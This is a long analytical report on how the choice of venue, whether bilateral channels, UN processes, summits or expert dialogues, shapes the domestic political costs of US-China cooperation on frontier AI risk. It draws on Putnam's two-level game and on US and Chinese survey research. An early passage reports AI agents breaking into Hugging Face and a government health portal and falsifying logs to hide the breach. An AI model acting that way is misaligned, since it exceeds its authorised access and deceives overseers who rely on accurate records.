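# Venues for US-China cooperation on frontier AI risk and the domestic politics that constrain them

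## How the choice of venue creates political costs at home

Since 2023, officials from the United States and China, the world leaders in AI research and investment, have discussed the dangers of AI at leaders' meetings, in trade talks, at the United Nations and at international AI summits. Scientists and former officials from the two countries have also met without speaking for their governments. Each of these settings is a venue, meaning a forum or channel with its own members, rules, publicity and legal form. Because the two countries are also rivals, a leader who cooperates in any venue may face a political cost at home, meaning a loss of support, votes, legislation or freedom of action. That cost depends partly on what the leader agrees to and partly on the venue.

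### Why rivals would cooperate at all

Frontier AI risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse, accident, loss of human control or military use. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that act on their own) built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the breach. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases as examples of what a warning system between Washington and Beijing would have to handle.

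Experts in both countries had described such dangers earlier. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by Chinese and American scientists and officials about AI that escapes human control. Because they searched for such statements, their collection shows that the worry exists on both sides but not how common it is. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, took a more systematic approach, coding 44 government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

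The simplest way to cooperate on a shared worry is to notify the other side when something goes wrong. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A warning would help both governments, whichever has the better models.

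Comparing tests requires a little more trust. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts to exchange methods for finding a model's dangerous abilities before its release and for keeping models within safe environments. Neither side would have to give up any capability.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Each would verify that the other complies, so neither would fear losing the race by holding back. But senior American officials doubt that verification is possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). In the same article, Daniel Remler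 of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that Beijing's dislike of uncontrollable AI does not mean it sees a problem that calls for a negotiated solution. Still, rivalry does not by itself rule out cooperation. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations.

### Four types of venue

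- A bilateral channel is an official line of contact between the two governments alone. It can stand by itself or sit inside something larger: in September 2026 the two sides discussed AI during consultations on trade, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.
- A UN body or process is open to nearly every state. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly.
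- A summit series gathers a selected group of governments, often with companies. The first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, produced the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and 27 other countries signed.
- An unofficial dialogue brings together experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. Diplomats call this Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials join in. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists from both countries and elsewhere, belong here.

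### The two-level game

The standard account of how diplomacy and domestic politics interact comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes a leader playing at two tables at once. At the first, Level I, the leader bargains with foreign counterparts. At the second, Level II, legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers decide whether they can accept the result. Putnam called this decision ratification, which covers far more than a vote on a treaty. It also includes cases where an agency declines to carry out a promise or a public outcry ends a negotiation. Ratification is not limited to democracies. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

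A country's win-set is the set of Level I deals that its domestic constituents would accept. Agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose the detail in the incident reports Washington would send is rated from 0, a bare notice that something happened, to 10, full logs and technical data about the model. American constituents would accept anything up to 5. Chinese constituents want at least 3, because a less detailed report wouldn't be enough to tell an accident from an attack. Any deal from 3 to 5 is therefore possible. If a spying scandal lowers the American limit to 4, a deal is still possible, and on better terms for the Americans, because their negotiators can truthfully say that Congress would accept no more. If the limit falls to 2, the win-sets no longer overlap and no deal is possible.

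Constituents compare a proposed deal with having no deal, not with an ideal one. The less they fear having no agreement, the smaller the win-set, or range of deals they would accept. Incidents matter politically because they can raise that fear. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued in November 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do. Listeners who accept this have a reason to fear having no channel with China, while those who think the danger is a hoax do not.

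Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks an agreement out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, in which he intends to keep it but cannot get the domestic support he needs. A president who promises to report AI incidents but has no legal power to make companies disclose them to him risks involuntary defection, which Beijing might find hard to distinguish from the voluntary kind.

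### Who sits at the domestic tables

On the American side, the audiences are voters, Congress, the agencies and the AI firms. Congress does not divide cleanly by party. When Semafor's *Debatable* collected senators' reactions to the planned talks in May 2026, the Republican James Lankford supported them, the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft likely. Hawkish views are still strong. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks both worried in June about China eroding America's lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the same race to argue against emergency regulation at home, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided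 US Congress struggles to act*. Some House Democrats urged diplomacy instead, according to a September press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The Los Angeles Times found administration officials divided over whether to negotiate at all. Firms have their own stake, and Anthropic's head of public policy told a forum that safety was impossible "from second place".

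In China the audiences are the Party leadership, the ministries, the firms and nationalist opinion, and their interests differ. The Los Angeles Times reported that in one week of September 2026 the country's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Party control, while the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of fearmongering. Chinese firms, most of which publish their models for anyone to download, would resist a safety deal that restricted this practice. Outsiders see little of how these interests interact. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of rules because there are no open hearings.

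Division at home can help a negotiator, but only when people want different things from a deal. Putnam gave an example with two possible agreements, which could here stand for incident notices and joint testing. Suppose 45 percent of constituents want notices but would rather have nothing than joint testing, another 45 percent hold the reverse view, and the last 10 percent prefer testing but would take either. Each agreement then beats no agreement by 55 to 45. If 90 percent instead accepted only notices, joint testing would fail. When people disagree only about how much to risk for a deal, hard-liners reduce the range of agreements that can win approval. American arguments over AI talks with China mostly look like this, since hardly anyone in Washington complains that a proposal asks too much of Beijing.

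### What turns a venue into a cost

The first political cost comes from being seen with the rival, and it arises before anything has been agreed. An opponent can use a picture of a leader shaking hands with Xi Jinping, but not one signature among 29. Publicity also draws in people who had not been paying attention. Putnam observed that such groups often care less about what is lost without an agreement, which is one reason diplomats value secrecy. His clearest example is the American arms-for-hostages deal with Iran, which both governments seem to have favoured but which collapsed once it became public.

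Another political cost comes from appearing to make a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend "parallel" steps, in which each country adopts a safety measure for its own reasons and tells the other about it, so nobody can ask what the president gave away. Trading chips for safety promises would invite that question, which is one reason they advise keeping export controls out of the talks. They also rule out discussing Chinese access to the best American models for now. Beijing faces a similar problem, since it would see pressure on its freely downloadable models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

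Some venues also raise fears that the United States would lose control to an international body. China officially supports discussing an AI governance institution within the UN framework, so an American critic can attack a UN process both as a constraint on the United States and as Beijing's preferred design. To limit this problem, the draft agreement on superintelligence would give decisions to a small council that begins with only the United States and China, each free to do its own verification. This addresses the objection to the UN, but it means that the United States would share governing authority with its rival.

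Agreements also differ in the legal approval they need. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can stop it. A joint statement needs no vote, which makes it quick to adopt and easy for a successor to drop. A vote may still be needed to put cooperation into practice, however. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A hostile legislature does not completely bind a conciliatory president. *The Ratification Premium* describes how dovish presidents can escape the constraints of their reputation by striking bargains with other elites.

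Linking an agreement to other issues can widen a win-set, as when a legislator accepts an unwelcome policy because the deal also brings jobs. It can also let an unrelated dispute halt cooperation. US-China talks on safety at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

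Finally, venues differ in how quietly a government can leave. An expert group can skip a year without press coverage, whereas cancelling a leaders' dialogue is a diplomatic event. Joining is safer for a government when it can leave quietly, but the other side then has less reason to believe that it will stay.

### Audience costs and plain criticism

Political scientists use "audience cost" strictly to mean the domestic penalty a leader faces for making a public threat or commitment and then retreating from it, which is narrower than unpopularity. Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Because of this penalty, the adversary can learn something about what a leader really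 wants from the decision to escalate.

Audience costs are the penalties leaders face for breaking public promises, and most of the attacks described above are not of this kind. A president who opens talks with Beijing without having promised anything may look soft, but he has not broken his word. If he had sworn never to slow American AI and then accepted limits, his critics could quote the promise against him. The same would be true of a leader who publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one. Publicity raises the penalties both for cooperating and for breaking a promise, but only the penalty for breaking a promise makes promises more credible. Criticism for cooperating at all just discourages leaders from trying. Researchers dispute how often leaders face audience costs in practice, since voters may care more about the policy than about consistency. Survey experiments can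 separate these two concerns.

### One promise in four venues

The US and Chinese governments could each promise to tell the other promptly when an AI agent developed on its territory has gained unauthorised access to important computer systems in the other country.

If the two leaders jointly announce an agreement to report AI incidents to each other, as they did with a less specific incident channel in September 2026, members of Congress can say that the president trusts a government that steals American technology, and that each report would show Beijing where American models are weak. Intelligence agencies may also worry about exposing those weaknesses. The president's best defence is to claim that America is winning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway for such talks. In Beijing, few officials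 would openly criticise Xi's own agreement. A security ministry that disliked admitting a loss of control would more probably send its notices late or include little information in them. If the concealment came out, it would damage the domestic standing of the leader who had made the promise in person.

A UN General Assembly resolution would make cooperation with the rival less conspicuous because many other states would be involved, and it would not need a Senate vote because such resolutions do not bind states. American critics would attack the UN instead, and would present even a bland text as a first step towards the institution Beijing wants. Chinese officials could more easily defend a promise to share information, because it fits their stated policy. Security agencies in both countries would raise the practical objection that they do not want to describe a weakness that has not been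 fixed to every member state. The resolution would probably mention sharing information without requiring any state to contact another.

A summit declaration involves a friendlier group of participants and a host who wants them to sign. In Washington, opposition may come from within the government. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Firms might fear that a voluntary commitment in a declaration will later become a legal reporting requirement. Beijing can decline to sign, as it did with the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, although a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the corporate pledges there.

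Experts cannot commit their governments to reporting incidents. They can recommend it, define an incident and suggest a threshold for reporting. Any political attack is then aimed at the participants. A member of Congress may ask why an American laboratory is discussing security flaws with Chinese scientists, or a Chinese university may decide that the next trip is unwise. Neither president has to defend the proposal, or report anything until officials adopt it.

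### Three tests of success

People who say that a venue "works" can mean one of three things. The weakest is that it keeps meeting, or resumes after a crisis or a change of government. The maritime talks meet this standard because they resumed after a gap of about twenty months and have been held twice a year since.

The second test is whether the venue produces agreement, meaning a text or commitment that both sides accept. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was an agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments' negotiations were about the timing and setting of the announcement.

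The third test is whether a government or company did something it would not otherwise have done. Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, comes close to passing. West Germany agreed to increase public spending, Japan to try to grow faster, and the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and almost all of this happened. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument until foreign pressure arrived. Putnam judged that without the summit the changes would very probably not have come on the same scale or schedule, though he admitted that this is hard to prove. For the incident promise, the equivalent evidence would be a company reporting a breach because a new rule requires it, and a notice reaching the other capital before the victim discovers the breach on its own.

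## What American voters reward and punish

Most Americans now want their government to cooperate with China, but most Republicans do not. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), 53 percent of adults favoured friendly cooperation and engagement in July 2025, up from 40 percent in 2024, while 44 percent preferred to limit the growth of China's power. Ipsos surveyed 2,148 people online, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. Support for cooperation rose most among Democrats, by 19 points to 66 percent, and rose from 44 to 56 percent among independents. Only 33 percent of Republicans agreed, leaving the widest gap between the parties since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

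A Democratic president who opened talks with Beijing would therefore start with the support of most of his party's voters, while a Republican would initially face opposition from most of his. But Republican voters may follow their leader. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reported in September that more than half of the public still favoured engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. By then Donald Trump had visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. The timing suggests that his example made engagement more acceptable to Republicans, although a poll cannot show that it did.

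Democrats' reasons for shifting also matter, because support that depends on disliking Trump may not outlast him. The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats disliked his version of competition with China and linked tariffs to higher prices. But dislike of Trump is probably not the whole explanation, because most Democrats still support better relations with China even though he has begun courting Xi, according to *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle* (2026), a pro-engagement opinion article in Responsible Statecraft.

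Many people who want to cooperate with China still dislike it. The Business Times' *Are Americans really warming to China?* (2026) reports that only 27 percent viewed China favourably in March 2026, up from 14 percent in 2023. According to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), 28 percent of Americans considered China an enemy in November 2026 and another 32 percent unfriendly, while 21 percent called it friendly or an ally. Montanaro's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) reported in May that Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but wanted a strong trading relationship with it.

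Older voters are the most likely to object to cooperation with China. Responsible Statecraft cites a Manhattan Institute poll in which 45 percent of Republicans under 50 saw China as a power to cooperate with and 24 percent saw it as an adversary. Among Republicans over 65, the figures were 18 and 67 percent. The article also cites a survey in which only 3 percent of Americans worried about competition with China in their daily lives. A president can probably take an unpopular position on a subject so few voters worry about without losing many votes, at least until an opponent or a scandal draws attention to it.

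### Controlling AI and staying ahead

Concern about AI is more bipartisan than goodwill towards China. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

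When polls make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, more choose safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April survey preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But people who do not have to choose often want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but more wanted to slow it down. The government can slow AI at home and stay ahead only if China also slows down or is already well behind. That is a reason to want an agreement with China, but neither survey asked about one.

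Two surveys suggest that around four in ten Americans care a great deal about leading in AI and about another third care less strongly, though support can look stronger or weaker depending on how pollsters group the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that when 2,000 people were asked in the spring of 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or more. RAND called this a "resounding yes" to the idea of a race that America must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important,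 by 54 percent to 34 percent.

RAND also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from general attitudes towards China and not from fears about AI in particular. If so, explaining the technology better would do little to reassure people who oppose working with Beijing.

Trump's confidence in America's lead may give him room to talk to Xi, but most voters do not share it. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Even among Republicans, 30 percent put China ahead and 17 percent the United States. A president who defends cooperation by saying that America is winning must first persuade his own supporters that it is. But people who think America is behind have less to lose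 if both countries agree to slow down. None of the surveys tested whether these voters are more likely to reject the president's argument or to welcome a slowdown.

### Voters like a deal more than its possible contents

From 1 to 5 May 2026, shortly before that month's Beijing summit, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for American Compass, a conservative think tank (American Compass AI and China Survey, 2026). Sixty-six percent wanted Trump to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, 12 percent wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further, and 22 percent were unsure.

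American Compass classed 39 percent of respondents as China hawks because they regarded China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even these hawks favoured a deal by 55 to 24 percent. The question was about economics and named Trump, so some of the support may have come from people who trust him or want lower prices. Their support for this deal does not mean they would accept an agreement on AI safety.

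They were much less willing to give China the means to build better AI. In the same poll, 58 percent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 percent would have allowed only less advanced chips and 9 percent would have sold the best ones. Support for a complete ban ranged from 50 percent among Democrats to 67 percent among Republicans. American Compass itself campaigns for such a ban, but the Chicago Council found similar views in 2025, when 68 percent supported a ban on selling China sensitive high-tech products in general. But Democratic support had fallen from 78 to 56 percent in a year, so even this agreement between the parties was weakening.

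Fear of AI can be a reason to oppose chip exports, which complicates the idea that it favours cooperation. Among people who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while 17 percent chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Someone who fears AI may therefore want to talk to Beijing about accidents and also deny it the technology. That person might accept a safety agreement that kept export controls, but would see trading chips for safety promises as arming an adversary.

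A rival's behaviour can also change what Americans support. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* describes a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, conducted with the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project from 25 April to 5 May 2025. In the survey, 39 percent of Americans favoured developing AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup added that another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. Although the headline names China, Axios describes the condition only as another country developing such weapons.

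The 14-point rise means that, on balance, about one in seven Americans switched to supporting the weapons when a rival was building them. These people oppose the weapons only while other countries hold back, so a president who could show that China was holding back might keep their support for restraint. Gallup did not test this, and it would probably depend on whether people believed the evidence. If nobody could check a promise from Beijing, they could still assume that China was building the weapons.

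None of these surveys asked Americans directly about an AI agreement with China. It is reasonable to guess from them that a simple exchange of incident warnings would be more popular than anything involving chips, because it serves the nearly universal wish to keep AI under control and gives away little. This guess becomes less certain as the warnings include more technical detail, because an opponent could then call them a technology transfer.

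### The hawk's advantage

Opinion also depends on who makes the offer. Political scientists study this with survey experiments, which give random groups of people different versions of a story and compare their answers. In one common design, a fictional president known for favouring either military force or diplomacy makes a peaceful gesture towards a rival or keeps existing policy. American respondents tend to react better to the gesture when it comes from the president known for favouring force. This is called the hawk's advantage, and the familiar example is Richard Nixon, an anti-communist who visited Beijing in 1972.

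There are two main explanations. The first is that voters learn more from a hawk's gesture, because they know he dislikes concessions and assume he would offer one only if it were a good idea. A dove might have offered it anyway. The second is that voters see a hawk who makes peace as moderate, but the same act by a dove confirms their suspicion that he is soft.

These invented figures show how researchers measure the hawk's advantage. Suppose 50 percent of people approve of a hawkish president who keeps policy unchanged, and 54 percent approve of a dovish one who does the same. After a peaceful gesture, approval is 46 percent for the hawk and 42 percent for the dove. The gesture lowers the hawk's approval by 4 points and the dove's by 12, so the hawk has an advantage of 8 points even though he also loses support. Comparing only their approval after the gesture would show a difference of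 4 points and miss half the effect, because the dove was more popular to begin with.

Doves can make up for this disadvantage by making concessions to hawks. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, deals with arms control treaties, which need Senate approval. A dovish president can win over hawkish senators with extra concessions, for example on defence policy, and their endorsement then reassures the public. These extra concessions are the premium in the title. On AI, the obvious concession would be tighter controls on chip exports, which American voters like. But this could ruin the agreement by making it less acceptable to Beijing.

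A joint statement needs no vote, so a dovish president avoids the premium but also goes without the endorsement. A hawkish president needs the endorsement less, so informal bilateral agreements should suit hawks better than doves. This is an inference from research on treaties, and no experiment described here has tested it on AI.

A hawkish reputation that helps a leader at home can hurt him abroad. In experiments about rivalry in the Arctic, Americans read that a fictional Russian leader was closing military bases there. They were generally more suspicious of his motives when he was a hawk. When the United States had the stronger forces there, they were also less willing to reciprocate if he was a hawk than if he was a dove. When Russia had the stronger forces, few people wanted to reciprocate with either kind of leader, and the dove did better only if he closed enough bases to change the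 balance of power. If Chinese audiences think similarly, Trump's toughness could protect an AI agreement from criticism in Washington but make his promises harder to believe in Beijing.

It is also unclear how well the hawk's advantage applies to Trump. The presidents in these experiments are fictional and described in a sentence or two, whereas Americans have known Trump for years and mostly judge him along party lines. He has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain, so a safety agreement with Beijing would contradict his reputations on both AI and China, which might convince people that the danger is real. But in the October AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and people who distrust him on AI have less reason to treat his change of mind as good evidence.

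The same method could measure audience costs on AI. One group would read about a president who accepted limits on American AI after swearing never to, and another about a president who accepted the same limits without ever having ruled them out. The policy would be identical, so any difference in approval would have to come from the broken promise. None of the studies here includes this comparison.

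### Who should write the rules

Two large studies used conjoint experiments to find out what kinds of AI governance people prefer. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people will choose a proposal.

For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India between June and August 2024. The survey's proposals for international AI governance varied in the number of participating countries, the method of enforcement, the subject, and who led the drafting. The leader could be the UN, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together. People in all six countries preferred UN leadership and wide participation,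 and they supported some kinds of enforcement.

A president could cite this result in favour of taking AI to the UN, but it is weak evidence on whether Americans would prefer the UN to a direct deal with Xi. Every proposal in the experiment was multilateral, with at least 40 participating countries, so someone who chose a UN-led agreement over a Chinese-led one may still have preferred a bilateral deal to both. The study also varied who wrote an agreement, not where governments negotiated it, and China can influence a text that the UN formally leads.

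Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking whether people want an international agreement at all. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China. Respondents compared proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and operated at either the national or the international level.

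Across all seven countries, people choosing between pairs of proposals picked those that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preference for international over national governance was about a quarter as large. It was stronger for AI in warfare, where one country's choices most clearly affect others.

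Respondents in the United States and China did not share the preference for international regulation. Americans showed no clear preference between the national and international levels, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with the two countries' position as the leading AI powers, and note that opinion on trade and the environment also tends to follow a country's competitive position. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to tell a survey company that their government should share its authority, although it is hard to know how much this affected the result. Americans clearly put safety ahead of innovation. In China the difference went the same way but was not statistically significant.

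The two studies' American results are compatible. Americans prefer the UN to lead when every option is international, but they show no preference for international regulation when domestic regulation is also an option. A president who chooses the UN therefore cannot expect much credit for internationalism itself, and would do better to present the agreement as a way to make AI safe.

### For whom a multilateral venue gives political cover

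Supporters of multilateral venues expect them to give leaders political cover, or protection from criticism at home, because joining many other countries looks less like making a private bargain with a rival. Foreign aid allows a rough test of this, since the United States can give money to a country directly or through a body such as the World Bank.

*The choice for multilateralism* (Milner and Tingley 2012) argues that a country working through an international institution gives up some control over the results but gets others to share the burden. In 1999 Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin told Congress that for every dollar America put into the World Bank's fund for cheap loans, others lent roughly $8.50. Critics complained that Congress could not see where the money would go, and in the 1980s some members of Congress were furious that World Bank loans were going to China. Milner and Tingley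 expected people, especially conservatives, to mind the loss of control more when their aims differ from the institution's.

Support for the multilateral option varied greatly from survey to survey. In 2000, pollsters told 577 people that joint efforts would make other countries more likely to do their fair share, and that acting alone would give America more control and credit. Given both arguments, 59 percent chose joint efforts. Milner and Tingley later asked a question without either argument, and support for the multilateral option was 34 percent in the autumn of 2008, 27 percent in 2009 and 28 percent in 2010. Only the question with arguments found majority support, but it also mentioned the UN, while the later ones mentioned the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, so the arguments may not explain the whole difference.

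Conservatives were less likely to choose the multilateral option in every survey. Milner and Tingley's estimate for 2009 implies that if one person has a 50 percent chance of choosing it, an otherwise similar person one step more conservative on a five-point scale has about a 37 percent chance.

The bilateral alternative also mattered, because the president largely controls it. In an experiment reported in *The choice for multilateralism*, Milner and Tingley asked people during the 2008 election campaign how they would like aid delivery to change if John McCain or Barack Obama won. They expected people who disagreed with the president to lean towards international organisations, and found some support for the general idea. If the same applies to AI, Democrats would prefer the UN to a channel run by Trump, but would feel less need for it under a president they trust. Republicans might become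 a little more tolerant of international bodies under a Democratic president, though probably not of one in which China has a large role.

Experiments during Trump's first term found a similar division over membership of international organisations. Republicans tended to support leaving them and Democrats tended to oppose it. Describing a withdrawal as good for the national interest raised support for it, mainly among independents. A president who took an AI agreement to the UN would thus give a future opponent the chance to campaign on withdrawing.

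But conservatives do not object to every international body. In experiments about funding, they became more willing to pay for an organisation when they learned that the money gave the United States influence over it. Liberals who learned this preferred to pay less. This suggests that an American veto, or a seat on a small governing council, would protect a president from conservative criticism better than a long list of signatories would. It might also lose the president some goodwill among liberals.

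Multilateral cover therefore seems to work best with liberals and people who already favour international cooperation, who are also the least likely to attack a president for talking to China. In 2025, 66 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans wanted to cooperate with Beijing, so a Republican president would face opposition mainly from his own party, where involving the UN is more likely to add an objection than to remove one. He may do better with a bilateral channel that he controls and can defend with his own reputation. A multilateral venue is more useful to a Democratic president because his supporters value it, but Republicans would still accuse him of being soft on China.

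The evidence from aid may not carry over to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's left-right position did not affect which kind of AI regulation they preferred, although a general willingness to give up some sovereignty did. Their result combines seven countries, so American liberals and conservatives could still differ. The case for burden sharing is also weaker for AI. Other countries can add a great deal of money to an aid fund, but they would not add much to what the United States and China, which develop most of the leading AI models, could tell each other about accidents. The worry about control could be stronger than it is for aid, because China would help run the institution.

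None of the studies described here varies only the venue of an AI deal between the United States and China. An experiment that did so would keep the terms fixed, such as a promise to report break-ins by AI agents. Randomly chosen groups would read that the two presidents had agreed to the terms at a summit, that trade negotiators had added them to a larger deal, that they were part of a UN resolution, or that officials had adopted them after experts proposed them. The experiment would also vary the president's party, and half of each group would read a senator's attack on the deal as a gift to Beijing. If the venue gives political cover, the attack should reduce approval less for some venues than for others.

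## Domestic pressures on Beijing

Xi Jinping has reasons to care how an AI agreement he signs looks at home, even though no opposition party can campaign against it. Myrick and Wang's *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* reviews research suggesting that the Communist Party, which has long based its claim to rule on economic growth and nationalism, has relied more on nationalism as growth has slowed. A leader whose authority rests partly on standing up for China could lose some of that authority if he seems to give way to Washington.

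### Nationalist opinion and its uses

Chinese leaders have more control than an American president over how the public hears about a deal. Censors can delete criticism, and state newspapers can present a concession as a victory. But officials benefit when foreigners believe that Beijing cannot control public opinion. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often describes popular nationalism as a limit on what it can concede. In Putnam's terms, this is a claim of a small win-set. Foreign governments monitor Chinese social media partly to judge such claims, but they cannot easily tell whether censors left angry posts online because the posts were useful to Beijing.

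When Donald Trump threatened tariffs in 2018, the Chinese government asked the public how it should respond. According to *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), the leadership later cited public support to justify its retaliation. It is hard to tell from outside whether the leadership was following public opinion or using it as an excuse.

The evidence is firmer that Chinese leaders can face audience costs. PoliSciData summarises two survey experiments, published by Weiss and Dafoe in 2019, in which Chinese citizens disapproved more when their government threatened force and then did nothing. But they supported vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they approved more of restraint when propaganda linked it to future success. A government that avoids specific threats can therefore sound tough and still compromise later. On AI, this gives Beijing a reason to denounce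 American "hegemony" in general terms without setting a condition that it might have to drop.

### When citizens accept backing down

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested how a leader could make a retreat more acceptable. In a 2015 survey experiment, people in China read about a leader who made concessions in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval was higher than for concessions alone when he also promised economic sanctions in place of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accepted UN mediation. It was lower, especially among nationalists and hawks, when he backed down in the face of American military threats.

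An earlier survey by the researcher Andrew Chubb, described in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), also suggests that nationalism does not rule out a role for the UN. More than 61 percent of respondents approved of submitting China's island disputes to UN arbitration, and more than 57 percent approved of seeking a compromise through negotiation. But respondents could approve of several options, and 41 percent agreed that sending troops should be an option in a crisis over the Japanese-controlled Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands.

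These results suggest that the UN gives a Chinese leader some political cover, perhaps with a wider public than in the United States, where it appeals mainly to liberals. Quek and Johnston did not test whether the UN gives more cover than a direct deal with Washington. The leader in their experiment was also retreating from a territorial conflict, whereas a promise to report AI incidents need not involve a retreat. The finding about threats may be more useful for AI talks. Xi may find a safety agreement harder to defend if Washington threatened Chinese companies before obtaining it. But the experiment tested only military threats, and economic ones might provoke less anger.

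### Chinese reactions to American polarisation

US policymakers often worry that quarrels at home encourage rivals to push harder. Myrick and Wang tested this idea in an online survey of 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. The sample matched the 2020 census by age and sex, but online respondents in China tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the rest of the population. Half of the respondents read four screens of text and pictures about American polarisation, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The text came from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The other half went straight to the questions.

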